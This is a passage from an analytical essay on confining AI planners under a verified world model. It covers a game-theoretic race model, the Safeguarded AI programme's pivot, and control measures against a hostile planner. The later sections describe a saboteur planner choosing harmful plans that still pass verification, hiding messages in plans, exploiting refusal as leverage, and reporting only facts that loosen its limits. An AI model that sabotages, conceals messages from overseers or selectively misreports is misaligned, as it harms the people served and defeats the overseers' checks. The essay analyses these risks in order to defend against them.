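Confining a planner puts its developer at a disadvantage if competitors don't do the same. A company can rent an existing pretrained model without first writing a world model or paying for simulated practice. Pretrained models also improve quickly. In May 2026 Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director of the Safeguarded AI programme, cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

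If a pretrained planner does a job better or sooner than a confined one, customers will choose it, and its developer can spend the income on improving it. The developer of the confined planner must then give up confinement or lose the market. In both cases, the planners people use have broad knowledge.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They were writing about automated AI research, but a developer who gave up pretraining would face the same pressure.

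### A two-player model of the race

Dalrymple included a simple model of this competition in the 2024 thesis. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose between mainstream AI and a safe design. A player who chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until the danger from uncontrolled AI has passed. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, and an accident is worth 0 to both players.

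In the model, the safe design keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the value of mainstream AI. If a mainstream player wins without an accident, the loser keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the winner's value. Dalrymple sets $\beta$ at 10%.

The safe design costs money only during a restricted period of $T$ years, when it earns a fraction $\alpha_0$ of what mainstream AI would earn. Dalrymple discounts later years at 5.33% a year, so that $\gamma = 1/1.0533$ and

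$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T.$$

With $T = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 16.9\%$, $\alpha$ is about 0.663. Nearly all of that comes from the years after the restrictions end.

Dalrymple also assumes that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident and the safe design 0.6%, and that a safe player wins only 5% of races against a mainstream one. A player who loses to a safe one would still keep 99% of the winner's value, because a safe winner would share the benefits.

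These assumptions determine each player's average payoff. For example, a mainstream player facing a safe one wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those wins, which contributes 0.475. In the remaining 5%, it loses and shares the safe player's benefits, which adds about $0.049\alpha$.

| Choices | Payoff | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.663$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | $0.989\alpha$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
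| Mainstream against safe | $0.475 + 0.049\alpha$ | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Safe against mainstream | $0.0475 + 0.050\alpha$ | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Both mainstream | 0.275 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Type of game | | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

When $\alpha$ is below about 0.28, the game is a *deadlock*. Each player prefers both racing to both being safe, so they have no agreement worth making.

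When $\alpha$ is between about 0.28 and 0.51, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. For example, at $\alpha = 0.4$, switching from safe to mainstream AI raises a player's payoff from 0.40 to 0.49 if the other player chooses safe AI, and from 0.07 to 0.28 if the other player chooses mainstream AI. Each player therefore chooses mainstream AI and gets 0.28, although both would get 0.40 if they both chose safe AI.

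When $\alpha$ is above about 0.51, the game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is the safe design or mainstream AI. With $\alpha = 0.663$, a player should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57% sure that the other will too. With five independent rivals, any one of whom could start the race, it would have to be about 89% sure of each.

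The thesis charts these results, but the chart's text description is confusing. The description limits the stag hunt to periods of up to 14 years and economic value above 50%, yet it places a point with 13 years and 6% inside that region. The formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.54 at that point, so it is a stag hunt. The 14-year and 50% limits are roughly where the boundary meets the two axes. If the safe design earned nothing during the restricted period, the period could last about 13 years, and if the period never ended, the design would have to earn about 51%.

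The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. With Dalrymple's other figures unchanged, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of an accident is below about 34%. That chance must be above about 93% for the safe design to be the better choice whatever the other player does. Many people who build AI would put the chance far below 34%, and for them an agreement would be hard to keep without enforcement.

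### Applying the model to confinement

Dalrymple's safe design starts from a pretrained frontier model, so it is not confined, and the thesis does not apply the game to confinement. We can extend the game by supposing that confinement makes the safe design less useful. Even if confined planners earned nothing for ten years, $\alpha$ would fall only from 0.66 to 0.59, and the game would still be a stag hunt.

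In this model, the loss of capability does most of its harm by prolonging the restrictions. If less capable planners took 20 years instead of 10 to end the dangerous period, $\alpha$ would fall to 0.46 and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at about 17 years.

Confinement also adds little safety if the safe design already has only a 0.6% chance of an accident. But that figure could be too low if the world model is unsound. If the true chance were 10% with a knowledgeable planner and confinement cut it to 0.6%, two safe players would be willing to give up nearly a tenth of the design's value for confinement.

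### The Safeguarded AI programme's change of course

ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team to develop the AI systems that the thesis describes, but it cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities by default, and thought ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding.

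The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools instead. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, fleets of AI agents will use these tools to produce programs and models that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA plans to release the tools openly, and Dalrymple hoped frontier developers would train their models on them. The programme may therefore make broadly trained models better at formal reasoning.

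The programme is also less ambitious in the 2026 thesis than in the first, when it hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers a timely consensus less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

This supports part of the competition argument. A specialised project can lose much of its value before it begins if general models are improving fast enough. But the cancelled team would have adapted frontier models, and nobody gave confinement as a reason for the decision, so it is little evidence of how well a confined planner would compete. Ammann also lists as an open question whether developers will still be able to steer frontier models reasonably well through 2030. If they can't, confinement would become more attractive.

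### Where customers need a certificate

Some customers can't use a planner that nobody can certify. The 2024 thesis favours applications where unreliability currently keeps AI out. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber gave power infrastructure as an example and suggested that a certificate might put the chance of a plan leaving its safe limits at one in a million. A pretrained planner's broad abilities are of little use to such customers until its plans pass the check.

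This protects verified planners from unverified competitors, but confined planners still have to compete with unconfined ones. The certificate covers the plan, so a pretrained planner can get one too. In the earlier example about booking extra power, both planners' plans pass, but the one that knows about televised football saves £300 an evening.

Over a year, confinement would cost that operator about £110,000. If an hour of overload on line A does £10,000 of damage, confinement must prevent at least 11 hours of overload a year to cover its cost. An operator that pays for the damage might accept that trade. If most of the damage falls on people who lose power, the operator has less reason to accept it, and a regulator might have to require confinement.

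### Rules for everyone

A rule that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage. Auditors could enforce it by repeating a planner's training from the recorded inputs, if the training was deterministic. But the rule would have to apply wherever competitors can operate, and nobody has yet agreed on such a rule.

To address the danger that someone else deploys unsafe superintelligence first, Dalrymple proposed effectively worldwide limits on computing power, with monitoring to enforce them. This would make large pretraining runs harder to hide. But the limits wouldn't by themselves favour confinement, because practice in a simulator also uses a lot of computing power. Nor would they remove the pretrained models that people already have.

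Kolly and Segerie objected that the Open Agency Architecture has a high *alignment tax*, meaning that building AI safely takes many more resources than building it unsafely. They expected that the major developers would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. Because the plan also needs near-human-level AI to write the world model, the pause would have to come when the race was most intense. A later review of the plan called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected, but added that other plans have the same problem.

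Dalrymple thought that leaders would be more willing to join a coalition if it offered everyone a better outcome than racing. This assumes they believe that even the winner of a race could face a catastrophe, which also makes the two-player game a stag hunt. Dalrymple's roadmap called for commitments from AI companies by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029. Governments may not move that fast. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow to act.

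### Voluntary delay

Anthropic has recently accepted some delay on its own. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on safety could keep up. In a second essay in November, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls this a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

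The delay is evidence that a company will give up some of its lead for safety, as is Moonshot's acceptance of a lower hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But both sacrifices were small. The six-week delay is about one ninetieth of the ten-year restricted period in Dalrymple's game. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered the essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough.

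Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Replacing a pretrained planner with a confined one would probably set a company back much more.

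Amodei would like some measures to become law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses proposals that include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside companies and a speed limit on automated AI research. A company could follow all of these and still pretrain its planners on general text. Lifland argues that domestic rules would not provide enough time anyway, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

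Confinement remains possible under competition. A regulator could require it for a particular use, such as running a power grid, where it has few drawbacks. For general-purpose planners, the pressure to use broad knowledge looks very strong, and the only resistance so far has been small voluntary sacrifices.

### Requiring a unique solution

If planners will know more than the world model, developers can try to limit what they do with that knowledge. A hostile planner causes harm by choosing among plans that all pass the check. Ammann proposes requiring proof that the plan meets the specification and that it is the only solution to the task. The planner can then only submit that solution or decline to answer, so it has at most one bit of influence each time and can't hide a message in its choice of plan.

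In the power-line example, 51 plans pass if the planner uses whole megawatts, from 50 MW to 100 MW on line A. Choosing freely among them gives the planner about 5.7 bits of influence. If the task is to find the cheapest plan, only the 100 MW plan qualifies, which is easy to prove because each megawatt moved to line A saves £20 an hour. But this is also the plan that overloads the line in hot weather. Proving that only one plan qualifies stops the planner from using its knowledge of heat, but it doesn't correct the world model.

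It helps more in the example where the power station behind line A can run at full output on only 10 of the next 100 days, 10 of which will be hot. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 days, so a free choice gives the planner 44 bits of influence, and a saboteur could pick all the hot days. If every schedule costs the same, none is uniquely best, but people could make one so by adding a rule for ties, such as always using the earliest days. If hot weather is equally likely on any day, that schedule includes one hot day on average. A confined planner whose model contains nothing related to heat would also average one hot day, but with the rule for ties this holds even if the planner knows all about heat.

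The planner could still decline to answer. If the operator then uses a safe backup plan, with 75 MW on each line, declining wastes money but causes no overload. But if declining leaves the town without power, the planner can do serious harm through a single bit, the choice of whether to answer.

Requiring a unique answer also limits capability, because knowledge is often useful for choosing well. In the battery example, the planner that had read the literature needed far fewer tests because it could choose which candidates to test first. A fixed order of testing would remove that advantage. Many tasks, such as writing software, also have no natural rule that leaves only one acceptable answer.

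### Limiting the planner's choice

Ammann's looser option is to limit the entropy of the planner's choice instead of removing the choice. For example, a random process could draw eight possible schedules and let the planner pick one, which would give it at most 3 bits of influence. A saboteur that always picked the worst of the eight would get about 2.4 hot days on average, compared with 1 for a random schedule and 10 if it could choose freely.

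More generally, choosing among eight random plans can make any particular disaster at most eight times as likely as it would be with one random plan. That is reassuring if the disaster was already very unlikely. But influence adds up over repeated decisions, as information does over repeated tests on the real grid.

How developers set the limit matters because entropy is an average, so a planner can keep it low and still occasionally make an extreme choice. Suppose it submits the standard schedule 99% of the time and otherwise chooses freely among all 17 trillion. If every schedule is equally likely when it chooses freely, the entropy is only about 0.52 bits. That is under a limit of one bit, yet once in every 100 requests the planner could put all 10 days of full output in hot weather. A fixed limit on the number of options would prevent this.

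### Penalising complicated plans

Dalrymple would limit and penalise the complexity of plans, mainly to stop a superintelligent planner from hiding large messages in them. This would also restrict some sabotage, because a plan needs about 44 bits to name 10 scattered hot days but very few to name "the first 10 days".

But hot days often come together. If all 10 fell in a single heatwave, the saboteur would only have to name the first day. There are 91 possible starting days, so this takes about 6.5 bits, and a complexity penalty might well allow it. The penalty would also count against a careful planner that lowered the load on 10 scattered hot days, since its schedule would be as complicated as a saboteur's for the same days.

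### Moving the planner's knowledge into the world model

The planner's extra knowledge is most useful if the verifier can use it too. People would already review every change that other AI systems make to the world model, and developers could apply the same rule to the planner. The planner would then have to submit any fact missing from the model for review before relying on it.

Suppose the planner reports that line A can carry only 80 MW in hot weather, and engineers confirm it by measuring the line. Once they add this to the world model, the verifier rejects any plan that puts more than 80 MW on line A on a hot day. If one day in ten is hot, the average cost is £4,040 an hour, compared with £4,500 for a safety margin that holds line A to 75 MW all year. The planner can no longer use this error for sabotage, whether or not it is confined.

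A planner scored on cutting costs would have a reason to report facts that allow cheaper plans, but not facts that rule them out. If it reports that line A can carry 110 MW in a hard frost, the verifier will allow a plan that costs £3,800 an hour instead of £4,000. If it reports that heat lowers the line's capacity, the cheapest permitted plan on a hot day will cost £400 an hour more. Developers should therefore expect to hear less about limits that are too loose, which make a model unsafe, than about limits that are too strict.

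Developers could correct for this by rewarding the planner for every confirmed error it reports, whichever way the error affects costs. That reward wouldn't make a hostile planner honest, so they would still need other ways to find omissions, such as independent reviewers and measurements on hot days.
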